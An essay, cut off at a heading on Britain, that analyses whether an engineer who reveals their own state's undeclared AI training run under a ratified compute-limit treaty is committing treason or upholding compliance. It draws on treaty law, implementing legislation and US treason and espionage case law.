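# Exposing One's Own State's Breach of a Ratified AI Treaty: Treason or Compliance

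## The question and an example

A state that ratifies a treaty accepts it as binding, but states have broken ratified treaties in secret. A covert programme of any size needs scientists, soldiers, officials or contractors who know at least part of the truth. If one of them reveals it, the government in office will usually call it betrayal, while that person may claim to have upheld a commitment the country itself had made. This dispute has arisen over arms control more than once in the past hundred years, and it could arise again over treaties that limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

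As of December 2026, no treaty limiting the most advanced AI systems is in force, so nobody has had to choose whether to expose their own state's breach of one. Most of the evidence comes from arms control, secrecy law and survey experiments, and applying it to AI requires some care.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose a state has ratified a treaty, now in force, that requires its parties to declare every AI training run above a set amount of computation. In a training run, specialised chips adjust the internal numbers of an AI model over weeks or months until the model performs well. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips carry out. The treaty also creates an international organisation, the treaty body, to collect and check the declarations. An engineer at a government-funded laboratory comes across a run far above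 the set amount, looks for the declaration and finds none. The defence ministry ordered the run and classified it secret. The engineer is now an insider, meaning a person who knows of a covert programme through their work.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the fuller draft texts for a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards AI smarter than humans. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty in the example is milder, since it requires only a declaration. The draft's ceiling is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early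 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass 10²⁴ in a month (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds), and one hall of an ordinary data centre could house them. A ministry might keep a project of that size to a small circle, so few people would know what the engineer knows and the engineer would be easy to identify.

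The engineer could report to any of four recipients. A domestic channel is an authority inside the state that may lawfully receive a report, such as an inspector general, a court or a member of parliament. It could stop the run without any foreigner hearing of it, but it might also answer to the ministry that ordered the run, or lack the clearance to investigate. The treaty body could ask for an inspection, and what it learnt would probably reach every party to the treaty. The press would inform the public at home, but also every foreign intelligence service. Another party's government has the best means of checking the story and acting on it but, as a rival, also has the most to gain.

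### Signature, ratification and breach

Signing a treaty usually expresses an intention to join. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies most treaty rules, a state that has signed but not yet ratified need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the later formal act by which the state agrees to be bound, in many countries after a vote in parliament. The obligations start only when the treaty enters into force, and treaties among many states tend to require a minimum number of ratifications first. The engineer's state would have no duty to declare the run if it had only signed, but it has ratified a treaty that is in force, so the missing declaration is a breach.

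Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its internal law to justify not performing a treaty, so classifying the run as secret is no defence against the other parties. The classification may still be a good ground for prosecuting the engineer. Whether the run also breaks domestic law depends on how the country gives effect to treaties in its own law. Under Article 60, a breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and a material breach can entitle other parties to suspend or end the treaty. A forgotten form is unlikely to qualify, but a hidden military programme might, so the engineer's disclosure could end the treaty as easily as save it.

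Treaties on dangerous technology need verification because a state gains most from cheating when the others comply. Manheim (2026) argues in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that any AI agreement will be vulnerable to this, since a state that breaks away can hope for an enormous advantage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They find that inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres almost immediately if states let them in. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, so Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through their narrow supply chain. Even then, a determined state could split a forbidden training run among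 several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Most of the technical remedies need years of further research.

People who know the truth can fill part of that gap. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. They see strong precedent for these methods and think they can help check many kinds of claim, from what a model can do to how many chips a factory makes. This is expert judgement that no AI treaty has yet tested. Scher and colleagues also rely on whistleblowers to locate hidden chips and police a ban on certain research. Drafts like this raise the separate question of what protection for whistleblowers to write into the treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. But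 to the extent that a treaty relies on human sources, it will work badly in a country whose engineers regard reporting as treason.

### Whistleblower, leaker, spy, defector

Public debate about such people is often over which of four labels fits them. The labels overlap, and they conflate why a person discloses, to whom, and what, if anything, they get in return.

| | Usual motive | Usual recipient | Usual reward |
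|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | To stop or correct wrongdoing | Anyone with the power to act on it, inside the organisation or outside | None, though some laws pay awards |
| Leaker | Anything from conscience to a quarrel over policy | A journalist, without permission | Seldom money; sometimes influence |
| Spy | Money, ideology, grievance or fear of blackmail | A foreign government, in secret and often for years | Often payment |
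| Defector | A break with the state, or hope of safety and a better life | A foreign government, to which the person moves | Asylum, and often a new livelihood |

"Whistleblower" refers to a person's purpose and "leaker" to their method, so one person can be both. Commentators tend to pick the word that suits their view of the disclosure. Under the standard definition, which the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in 1985, a whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The definition does not require the recipient to be a compatriot. Spies and defectors both deal with a foreign government, but a spy stays in place and pretends to be loyal, whereas a defector drops the pretence by leaving.

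The labels "defector" and "whistleblower" both fit Vladimir Pasechnik, so they settle little about his case. He directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1989 he defected to Britain and described the programme to British intelligence. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had ratified in 1975. Pasechnik was a defector in that he informed a foreign government and was rewarded, but he disclosed the kind of information a whistleblower would be expected to disclose. The convention had set up no body that could have received it.

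What people call the engineer depends on who receives the report, even if the motive stays the same. Nearly everyone would call an engineer who goes to an inspector general a whistleblower. If the same facts go to a newspaper, the ministry will call the engineer a leaker, while its critics will still say whistleblower. A report to another treaty party's government will look like spying whether or not the engineer is paid, though payment would make the claim of conscience much harder to believe. A report to the treaty body is harder to label, because the body's staff and reporting lines are foreign, but the engineer's own state agreed to its existence and promised it this kind of information.

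### How things stand in December 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI in May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). No state appears to have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose latest entry is Albania's signature of 15 June 2026, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the European Union has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* states that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them by Council of Europe member states.

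The convention would do little for the engineer even with five ratifications. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit computation. Article 3 excludes national defence from its scope. It also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law, and largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use. A secret training run ordered by a defence ministry would be excluded as national defence, and very likely on the other two grounds too. Most covert state programmes would also fall outside the convention, since governments seldom hide AI work for reasons unconnected with defence or security. Commentators cited in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* had other complaints, including a lack of enforcement mechanisms.

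Apart from the convention, the main recent arrangements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are either voluntary or only agreements to talk. On 29 September 2026 the heads of large AI companies signed an accord at the White House, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the accord is only "morally binding" and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The accord therefore gives an insider who sees a company break it no official to report to.

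The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which both now call "super intelligence", and to open a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding covers the use of force but not the training of AI.

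A treaty like the one in the example may be a long way off. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. But pressure for international agreement has grown. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, and repeated a call to open negotiations on a binding instrument for autonomous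 weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### Treason or compliance

On one view, the engineer who reports the run betrays the country even if the law does not call it treason, since the legal definition is often narrower than the everyday one. A treaty is a promise between states, and the constitution entrusts certain offices with deciding how to perform it, when to renegotiate it and how to answer for breaking it. A laboratory employee holds none of those offices. The engineer sees one training run and none of the intelligence behind it, while the ministry may know that a rival is cheating on a larger scale. The engineer also accepted access to secrets on condition of silence, and no state can defend itself if everyone with a clearance keeps a private right to publish. A disclosure abroad cannot be undone. It reveals the site, the scale and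 perhaps the methods of the work as well as the breach, and it exposes fellow citizens to the other parties' response, which under the draft by Scher and colleagues could include sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, action to disrupt the project.

On the rival view, the engineer carries out what the country has already decided. The state ratified the treaty through its own constitutional procedure, while the hidden run is the act of a ministry that did not dare to defend it openly. A government that thought the treaty had become dangerous could have tried to leave it. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows withdrawal on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered a country's supreme interests. By staying in and cheating, the ministry benefited from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. The state already owes the treaty body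 the information that the engineer passes on, and the danger that the treaty exists to contain threatens the engineer's compatriots as much as anyone. Calling this treason assumes that the ministry and the country are the same thing, which is the point in dispute.

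## What ratification changes in a country's own law

The argument that the engineer's report is compliance depends on ratification making a treaty part of national law. If it does, anyone who reveals a breach of the treaty also reveals a breach of the country's own law. Whether it does varies by country, and sometimes by the wording of the treaty. In Britain, a treaty becomes part of national law only when Parliament passes a statute. In the Netherlands, ratification is often enough, and American lawyers still argue about whether it is in the United States. Ratification alone seldom makes the breach a crime in any country.

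### What the state owes other states

Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot justify a breach to the other parties by citing secrecy, a gap in its statutes or a ruling of its own supreme court. There is a rare exception under Article 46 for a state that joined a treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties.

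Both articles concern states' obligations to each other. Each country largely decides how to carry out those obligations at home. It can pass a statute, let its courts apply the treaty, or rely on ministers to comply. If ministers then break the treaty, the state has breached its international obligations, but no one has necessarily broken a domestic law. Article 27 implies that national law and a treaty can conflict, since a state would have no conflict to cite as an excuse if ratification always brought the two into line.

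### Direct and indirect entry

Some constitutions let treaties enter national law directly, on ratification or publication. Others first require an implementing law, a domestic statute or regulation that turns the treaty's promises into rules for people inside the country. Lawyers call the first system monist and the second dualist, though many countries mix them. The Dutch constitution is largely monist. Treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone take effect once published, and they override conflicting statutes. Even there, a duty on the government to send declarations to a treaty body might not take effect this way, because it is addressed only to the state.

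British courts give a treaty no domestic force until a statute implements it, because ministers make treaties and could otherwise legislate without Parliament. As a result, ministers can breach a treaty that no statute has implemented without breaking domestic law.

The High Court applied this rule to arms exports in a case that ended with the Court of Appeal's decision in *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025). In September 2024 the government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but exempted F-35 combat aircraft parts supplied to a shared international pool. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that the exemption broke the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention. The High Court declined to decide, because Parliament had not incorporated the obligations and the matter belonged to ministers answerable to Parliament. The Court of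 Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2025. It relied mainly on a narrower point about the government's export policy, and left open whether it would have drawn the limits of judicial review where the High Court did.

British judges sometimes consider an unincorporated treaty if domestic law gives them a "foothold". Tan (2025), in *R (Al-Haq) v Business and Trade Secretary*, describes cases in which the foothold was Home Office guidance that purported to give effect to a European convention against human trafficking. In Al-Haq's case, the published export criteria ruled out licences inconsistent with the Arms Trade Treaty but made an exception for special measures announced to Parliament, and the High Court found that the minister had used that exception. A ministry with a covert AI programme could not use a similar exception, because it would have to announce the training run.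 But the High Court also limited the earlier cases to individual rights under treaties whose incorporation was already confirmed. On that reasoning, a published promise to declare large training runs would probably not help a British engineer who exposed an undeclared one.

The United States Constitution looks more favourable. Its Supremacy Clause makes all treaties made under the authority of the United States part of "the supreme Law of the Land", together with the Constitution and federal statutes. *Medellín v. Texas* is the leading case on what this means in practice. José Ernesto Medellín was a Mexican national on death row in Texas. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States had ratified in 1969, gave him the right to have the Mexican consulate notified, but police had not told him of this right. Mexico sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which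 found in 2004 that the United States had violated the convention and owed 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Texas court refused, and the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2008 by six votes to three.

Nobody in the case disputed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally. The majority held that a treaty still becomes domestic law only if Congress has implemented it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and the country ratified it on those terms. Domestic courts can apply a self-executing treaty without an implementing law. The United Nations Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions, and the majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. The president could not make the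 judgment domestic law alone. According to the official summary reproduced by FindLaw, turning a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law is a task for Congress.

An American engineer would therefore have to look at the treaty's verbs. If the parties "undertake to declare" large runs, a court would probably read that as a promise of future action. "Shall declare" would be better for the engineer, but perhaps not enough, because the duty still falls on a government dealing with an international body. The treaty also could not make the run a crime. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) notes that lower courts have suggested treaty provisions creating criminal liability always need a statute, because the power to create crimes belongs to Congress.

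American lawyers also disagree about whether a treaty that courts cannot enforce still binds the president under domestic law. In 1989 William Barr, then head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed an opinion that unexecuted treaties do not legally bind the political branches. The department withheld the opinion from Congress even after a subpoena, and Barr's 13-page public summary omitted that conclusion, according to Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President’s Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took the opposite position in 2008, stating that all treaties, self-executing or not, are supreme law and that the president must ensure they are faithfully executed. The Just Security article supports the committee's position, on the ground that many federal laws bind officials even though no private person can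 sue to enforce them.

The Constitution's text refers to all treaties, which supports the critics of the 1989 opinion. Some language in the 2008 judgment favours Barr, although the justices were deciding what courts must enforce, not what a president must obey. So an engineer could reasonably argue that the ministry had broken American law even without a statute implementing the treaty, but could not count on a judge to agree. Mulligan mentions that some scholars think courts may apply a treaty that is not self-executing where nobody needs a right to sue, such as when a defendant relies on it in a criminal trial. This theory could matter more after an arrest, but an engineer who relied on it in a secrecy case would be taking a considerable risk.

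Article 15(4) of Russia's 1993 constitution makes the country's treaties part of its legal system and gives them priority over conflicting statutes. On paper, this puts a Russian engineer in a stronger position than an American one. But in 2003 Russia's Supreme Court instructed judges not to apply treaty provisions on crimes directly, because the offence has to be in the criminal code. Amendments in 2020 bar Russia from carrying out decisions of international bodies that rest on a reading of a treaty contrary to the constitution, so a treaty body's finding of a breach might have little effect. The formal rank of treaties is also a poor guide to how a Russian judge would treat a secret defence ministry project.

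China's constitution provides for the ratification of treaties but has no general rule on their place in domestic law, and practice varies by subject. Some commercial and maritime statutes direct courts to apply treaties, but China implemented its World Trade Organization commitments by amending its own laws. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide trade cases under those laws and, where several readings were reasonable, to prefer the one that fit the treaty. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the state to performing treaties in good faith but bars applying them in ways that harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. A ministry could cite that clause to defend the run. Without a domestic rule on declaring runs, an engineer in China would have little legal basis for claiming to have exposed illegality.

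### What an implementing law adds

A treaty's drafters can reduce these differences by obliging each party to pass an implementing law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is the best-known example in arms control. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII obliges each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing the same, and to extend its penal law to its nationals abroad. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, summarises this as a duty to criminalise the prohibited conduct in national penal law.

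The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's treaty body, quotes a model law in a note on Article VII. The secretariat that prepared for the OPCW's creation drafted this law. It takes the prohibitions almost word for word from Article I but opens with "No person shall", so that they apply to individuals, such as chemists, instead of governments. The note accepts administrative as well as criminal sanctions, which makes the duty slightly looser than it sounds. Parties must also inform the OPCW of the measures they have taken, so outsiders can find out whether a country has a law at all.

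Whether such a law applies to people who work for the state matters a great deal to the engineer. In several common-law countries, including Canada, a statute does not bind the Crown unless it provides for this. Section 5 of the Government of Canada's *An Act to implement the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development* is therefore headed "Binding on Her Majesty". The Government of Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* Act goes further and rules out both official capacity and superior orders as defences. If a law on AI training runs copied both clauses, the defence ministry's order would not be a defence for anyone who carried it out.

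Courts still decide how far an implementing law extends. Federal prosecutors in the United States used the country's 1998 chemical weapons Act against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), as Mulligan recounts, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Act to cover such a local crime. A statute on training runs would raise its own questions of scope, such as whether "person" includes a ministry or a contractor acting on its orders.

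A gap in the treaty may also carry over into the law that implements it. When the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the convention to private actors through the EU's AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither text would help an engineer on a secret military run in Europe.

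### From a promise abroad to a crime at home

The engineer's position improves as the treaty gains force in the country's own law. The table sets out five levels, from a treaty that creates a duty owed only to other states to one whose breach is a domestic crime.

| Rung | Force of the duty to declare the run | Example | What the engineer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It binds the state towards other states only | Britain before Parliament passes a statute | A broken promise to other countries, but no breach of national law |
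| 2 | It binds ministers, but no court will enforce it | The United States, on the Senate committee's view | An unlawful act, if that view of the constitution is right |
| 3 | Courts can apply it directly | A self-executing treaty in the United States | A breach of national law that is not a crime |
| 4 | A statute or regulation requires the declaration, on pain of a fine or loss of a licence | A chemical weapons law with administrative sanctions only | A breach of a plain domestic rule, unless the ministry is exempt |
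| 5 | A statute makes the breach a crime, for officials too | Botswana's chemical weapons Act | A crime in which colleagues, and perhaps the engineer, have taken part |

If a ratified treaty binds the state but is not part of its domestic law, the engineer can still claim to uphold a commitment that the country made through its constitutional procedure, but not to uphold its law. A German court treated the Treaty of Versailles this way in the 1920s, holding that it bound states and not citizens. The engineer also has fewer people to report to. An inspector general whose remit covers only breaches of national law might have nothing to investigate, which would leave the engineer to choose between staying silent and telling someone outside the government.

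If a national statute makes the training run a crime, the engineer hardly needs the treaty. Reporting colleagues to a prosecutor for breaking that statute does not depend on any duty to foreigners, and the accusation of serving foreign interests loses much of its force. Staying silent also becomes risky, because an engineer who keeps working on the run may become an accomplice. The report may still be a secrecy offence, since a state can make the run a crime and still punish people for disclosing it.

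The compliance argument is therefore weakest in a country that has ratified the treaty but passed no implementing law. Ratifying without legislating is also the easiest course for a government that wants to keep its freedom of action. Drafters of an AI treaty who want insiders to report should copy Article VII and require that the implementing law bind the state.

### Hard cases

Suppose the legislature authorises the run by statute after ratification. In the United States the later of a statute and a self-executing treaty prevails, as Mulligan explains, because courts apply the latest expression of the country's will. The run would then be lawful under American law but would still breach the treaty, and the engineer who exposed it would be opposing the legislature as well as a ministry. But American courts are slow to find that Congress meant to override a treaty, so a vague line in a defence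 budget for "advanced computing" should not be enough. In Russia the treaty would in principle prevail even over a later statute, while British courts would apply the statute.

A secret legal opinion that permits the run changes the law less but may help the people behind it more. Lawfare reports that on 23 December 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel gave the White House an opinion on the planned operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured him eleven days later. The opinion was classified until after the operation, when the Justice Department published it with heavy redactions, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026). A Just Security analysis found that the opinion treats the UN Charter as not binding on the president, at least in that context. The engineer could be like an official who saw the preparations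 for the operation but not the legal advice.

Such an opinion cannot repeal a statute or release the state from a treaty, so the run stays on the same rung. But if the only domestic duty is the disputed one on the second rung, the opinion in practice settles the dispute within the executive branch. It also shields those who relied on it. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* argues that an attorney general will be reluctant to prosecute officials who followed an earlier administration's opinion, because doing so would undermine the value of all such opinions. The engineer might therefore be prosecuted for exposing a crime even though nobody is prosecuted for committing it.

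Lawful withdrawal ends the treaty duty only from the date it takes effect. If the treaty requires three months' notice, a run that passes the declared limit in the second month is still a breach. Withdrawal also does not cancel earlier breaches. In March 2005, after losing the case over the 51 Mexicans, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the protocol under which Mexico had sued, yet everyone in *Medellín* still accepted that the judgment bound the United States. Because a state must notify the other parties when it withdraws, the engineer can usually check whether it has done so. An implementing law may outlast the treaty, because it normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it. A run over the limit could then be a domestic crime even though it no longer breached the treaty. Reporting it to a prosecutor would uphold the law, but reporting it to the treaty body would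 give foreigners information that the state no longer owed them.

An honest engineer is probably most likely to make a mistake when the treaty's wording is disputed. Suppose the treaty requires a declaration for any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ministry trains a model with 9 × 10²³, stops, and resumes some weeks later with another 6 × 10²³. Together the two stages exceed the limit by half, though neither reaches it alone. The Vienna Convention calls for a good-faith reading of the ordinary meaning of the words, which here favours the engineer if the pause had no technical purpose. Domestic courts are likely to give the ministry some latitude. In *Medellín* the US Supreme Court gave great weight to the government's own reading of a treaty. In Al-Haq's case the High Court held that judges should ask only whether the government's view is tenable when the point of international law is contentious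 and a ruling would impede foreign relations.

A government that believed its reading of the treaty was correct could have submitted it to the treaty body, so hiding both stages is some evidence of bad faith. This evidence is not conclusive, because ministries also classify lawful work. An engineer in this position has good reason to seek legal advice through a domestic channel before going further.

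The compliance argument is hardest to make for an executive agreement that no legislature approved. In American usage, a "treaty" needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, whereas presidents conclude executive agreements without that vote. Both bind the country internationally, so breaking either violates international law. At home, an agreement that Congress has approved by ordinary legislation can rank with a federal statute, but one that the president makes alone generally gives way to statutes on matters within Congress's powers. The Senate has declared that it will consider agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way only as treaties, and a president who put limits on military AI into an executive agreement would invite a dispute about whether the country had properly consented. The engineer could still point to a binding promise, but not to a decision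 the country made through its legislature.

Governments also exchange promises that are not legally binding. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report the more important ones to Congress and publish them, but Mulligan notes that the law exempts instruments based on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A secret understanding between two militaries about training runs could fall within that exemption. An engineer who revealed that their own side had broken such an understanding would be holding the government to a promise that Congress had never approved and might not have known about.

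## What treason and secrecy laws punish

An engineer who reported the undeclared run in peacetime would almost certainly not commit treason under American or British law. But American and British secrecy laws carry sentences of up to life in prison, so avoiding a treason charge may not help the engineer much. Russia defines treason broadly enough to include a report to the treaty body.

### Treason in the United States

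Article III of the Constitution defines treason as levying war against the United States or adhering to its enemies, giving them aid and comfort. A conviction requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act, meaning a visible step in carrying out the crime. Crane and Pearlstein explain in *Treason Clause* that the framers kept the definition narrow because repressive governments had used treason charges against legitimate opponents. Under the federal statute, which Just Security quotes, the penalty ranges from five years in prison to death.

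An engineer who sends out a document does not levy war. In 1807 the Supreme Court threw out charges against two associates of Aaron Burr, a former vice-president accused of plotting to overthrow the government in New Orleans. Chief Justice John Marshall held that recruiting troops and planning did not amount to levying war unless men had assembled to carry out the plot.

For the charge of adhering to enemies, a foreign nation counts as an enemy only if the United States is in open war with it, the treason scholar Carlton Larson explains in UC Davis School of Law's *Why 'treason' usually isn't treason*. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2017) reads the term slightly more broadly but still thinks it requires an armed conflict. He cites *United States v. McWilliams*, a Second World War case in which the court rejected treason allegations about help given to Nazi Germany between 1933 and 1940,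 because Germany became an enemy only in December 1941. On either view, another party to the AI treaty would not be an enemy in peacetime, even if it were a bitter rival. The engineer's position would change if the engineer kept reporting after war broke out, especially if the treaty body passed the reports to a party fighting the United States.

The leading case on aid and comfort is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cramer v. United States* (1945). In June 1942 Anthony Cramer met two German saboteurs in New York while FBI agents watched. The agents could testify that the three men drank and talked at length in public places, but not what they talked about. The court overturned Cramer's conviction because this evidence did not show that he had given the saboteurs any help. Cramer had also looked after about $3,600 for one of them. The justices thought this was more serious, but prosecutors had withdrawn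 the allegation because they could not prove it in the way the Constitution requires.

In wartime, the engineer could be in a worse position than Cramer on this element. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted an English judge's definition of aid and comfort, which includes any act that tends to weaken the country's power to resist its enemies. Disclosing documents about a military AI model could easily meet that definition.

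The engineer's best defence would then be a lack of intent to betray. *Cramer* requires the accused to have meant to betray the country by means of the act. A worker who strikes in a defence plant may help the enemy, but commits no treason without that purpose. The engineer could say that the purpose was to make the country comply with the treaty. But the justices also allowed juries to infer intent from an act's natural consequences, so a sincere motive would not guarantee acquittal. Two years later, in *Haupt v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that an act may help an enemy without being treason, but upheld the conviction of a man who had sheltered his saboteur son.

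The two-witness rule would also hinder a prosecutor. If the engineer sent the files electronically, perhaps nobody saw it happen. Staff of the treaty body might have witnessed an in-person handover, but they would be unlikely to testify. An admission to a newspaper would not remove the need for witnesses, because it is not a confession in open court.

American prosecutors have charged only one person with treason since 1954, an al-Qaeda propagandist indicted in 2006. Crane thinks prosecutors lost interest because Congress had given them easier charges, not because *Cramer* made treason too hard to prove, as lawyers often claim. The government brought nearly a dozen treason cases after that decision and won nearly all of them. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, argued that they had in effect been convicted of treason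 without its safeguards. An appeals court rejected the argument. Pearlstein is uneasy about this, because the Court in *Cramer* also warned that Congress could not avoid the two-witness rule by renaming the offence. The engineer's lawyers could raise the same argument, but espionage requires neither an enemy nor a duty of allegiance, and courts have usually treated such differences as enough to defeat it.

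### The Espionage Act

Two sections of the Espionage Act of 1917 matter most to the engineer. The U.S. Code's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government* (section 794) covers anyone who passes national defence information to a foreign government or its citizens, intending or having reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to the advantage of a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is life in prison, or death in certain cases, including those that directly concern a "major weapons system or major element of defense strategy". A prosecutor could argue that a secret military AI model fits that phrase, so an engineer who could not be guilty of treason in peacetime could still, in theory, face the death penalty.

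Section 793(d) of the U.S. Code applies to people with lawful access to defence information who wilfully pass it to "any person not entitled to receive it", whether or not the recipient is foreign. It would cover an engineer with a clearance who gave such information to a newspaper. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each offence.

Arguing that the report did the United States no harm would be a weak defence for the engineer under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet agent, paid a civilian investigator in US naval intelligence for the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities in the United States. The two men argued that the information was innocuous. The justices held that prosecutors need not prove injury to the United States if the information was to be used to a foreign nation's advantage, whether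 that nation was a friend or an enemy, because its status might change. An accurate report of a treaty breach is almost bound to give the other parties an advantage, since they learn from it that a rival is cheating.

The engineer could also rely on *Gorin*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court read the Act as requiring bad faith and thought that an intent to give a foreign government an advantage was unlikely where there was "no occasion for secrecy". The engineer could argue that there was no occasion to keep the run's existence secret, because the state had promised in the treaty to declare it. This argument is stronger for a one-line report that the run took place than for files on the model's design. But the justices were thinking of reports that the authorities had already published, and a judge would probably not treat a promise to disclose as disclosure.

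In *United States v. Heine*, an appeals court reviewed the espionage conviction of a man who had gathered information on American aircraft production for Germany. The judges reasoned that his conduct could be a crime only if sending the same reports to a friendly power in peacetime would also be a crime. They overturned the conviction because the information had come from public sources. An engineer who could prove the breach from public records of chip purchases and electricity contracts would therefore run much less risk than one who copied a classified file.

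Prosecutors still bring cases that involve friendly countries. In August 2026 Nathan Laatsch, a former Defense Intelligence Agency employee, pleaded guilty after passing secrets to an undercover FBI agent. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reports that he believed the agent represented a friendly foreign government. Laatsch faces up to life in prison when he is sentenced in January 2027, according to Belmore (2026) in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*. In November a former contractor, Abraham Lemma, admitted conspiring to send defence information to Ethiopia, which is not at war with the United States. He agreed to serve between 120 and 262 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). Officials quoted in that document spoke of betrayal throughout, although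 the charge was not treason. Neither man was exposing a treaty breach, so the cases show how far the statute extends but not how a jury would treat the engineer.

The same is true of cases involving leaks to the press. On 23 October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, who worked for a CIA contractor, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Gosztola's *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (2026) reports that he allegedly gave a journalist details from at least five classified reports. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026) reports that earlier that month prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, with two Espionage Act counts over a leak to the New York Times ten years before. Comey's lawyers say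 he is innocent.

The law is less clear about a report to the treaty body. Section 794 does not mention international organisations, but it covers foreign citizens and indirect delivery, so a prosecutor could rely on the nationality of the official who received the report. Section 793(d) would be the simpler charge. The engineer could reply that the treaty entitled the body to the information. But American courts usually use the classification rules to decide who is entitled, and under those rules a foreign inspector would not be cleared without the government's approval.

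### Britain

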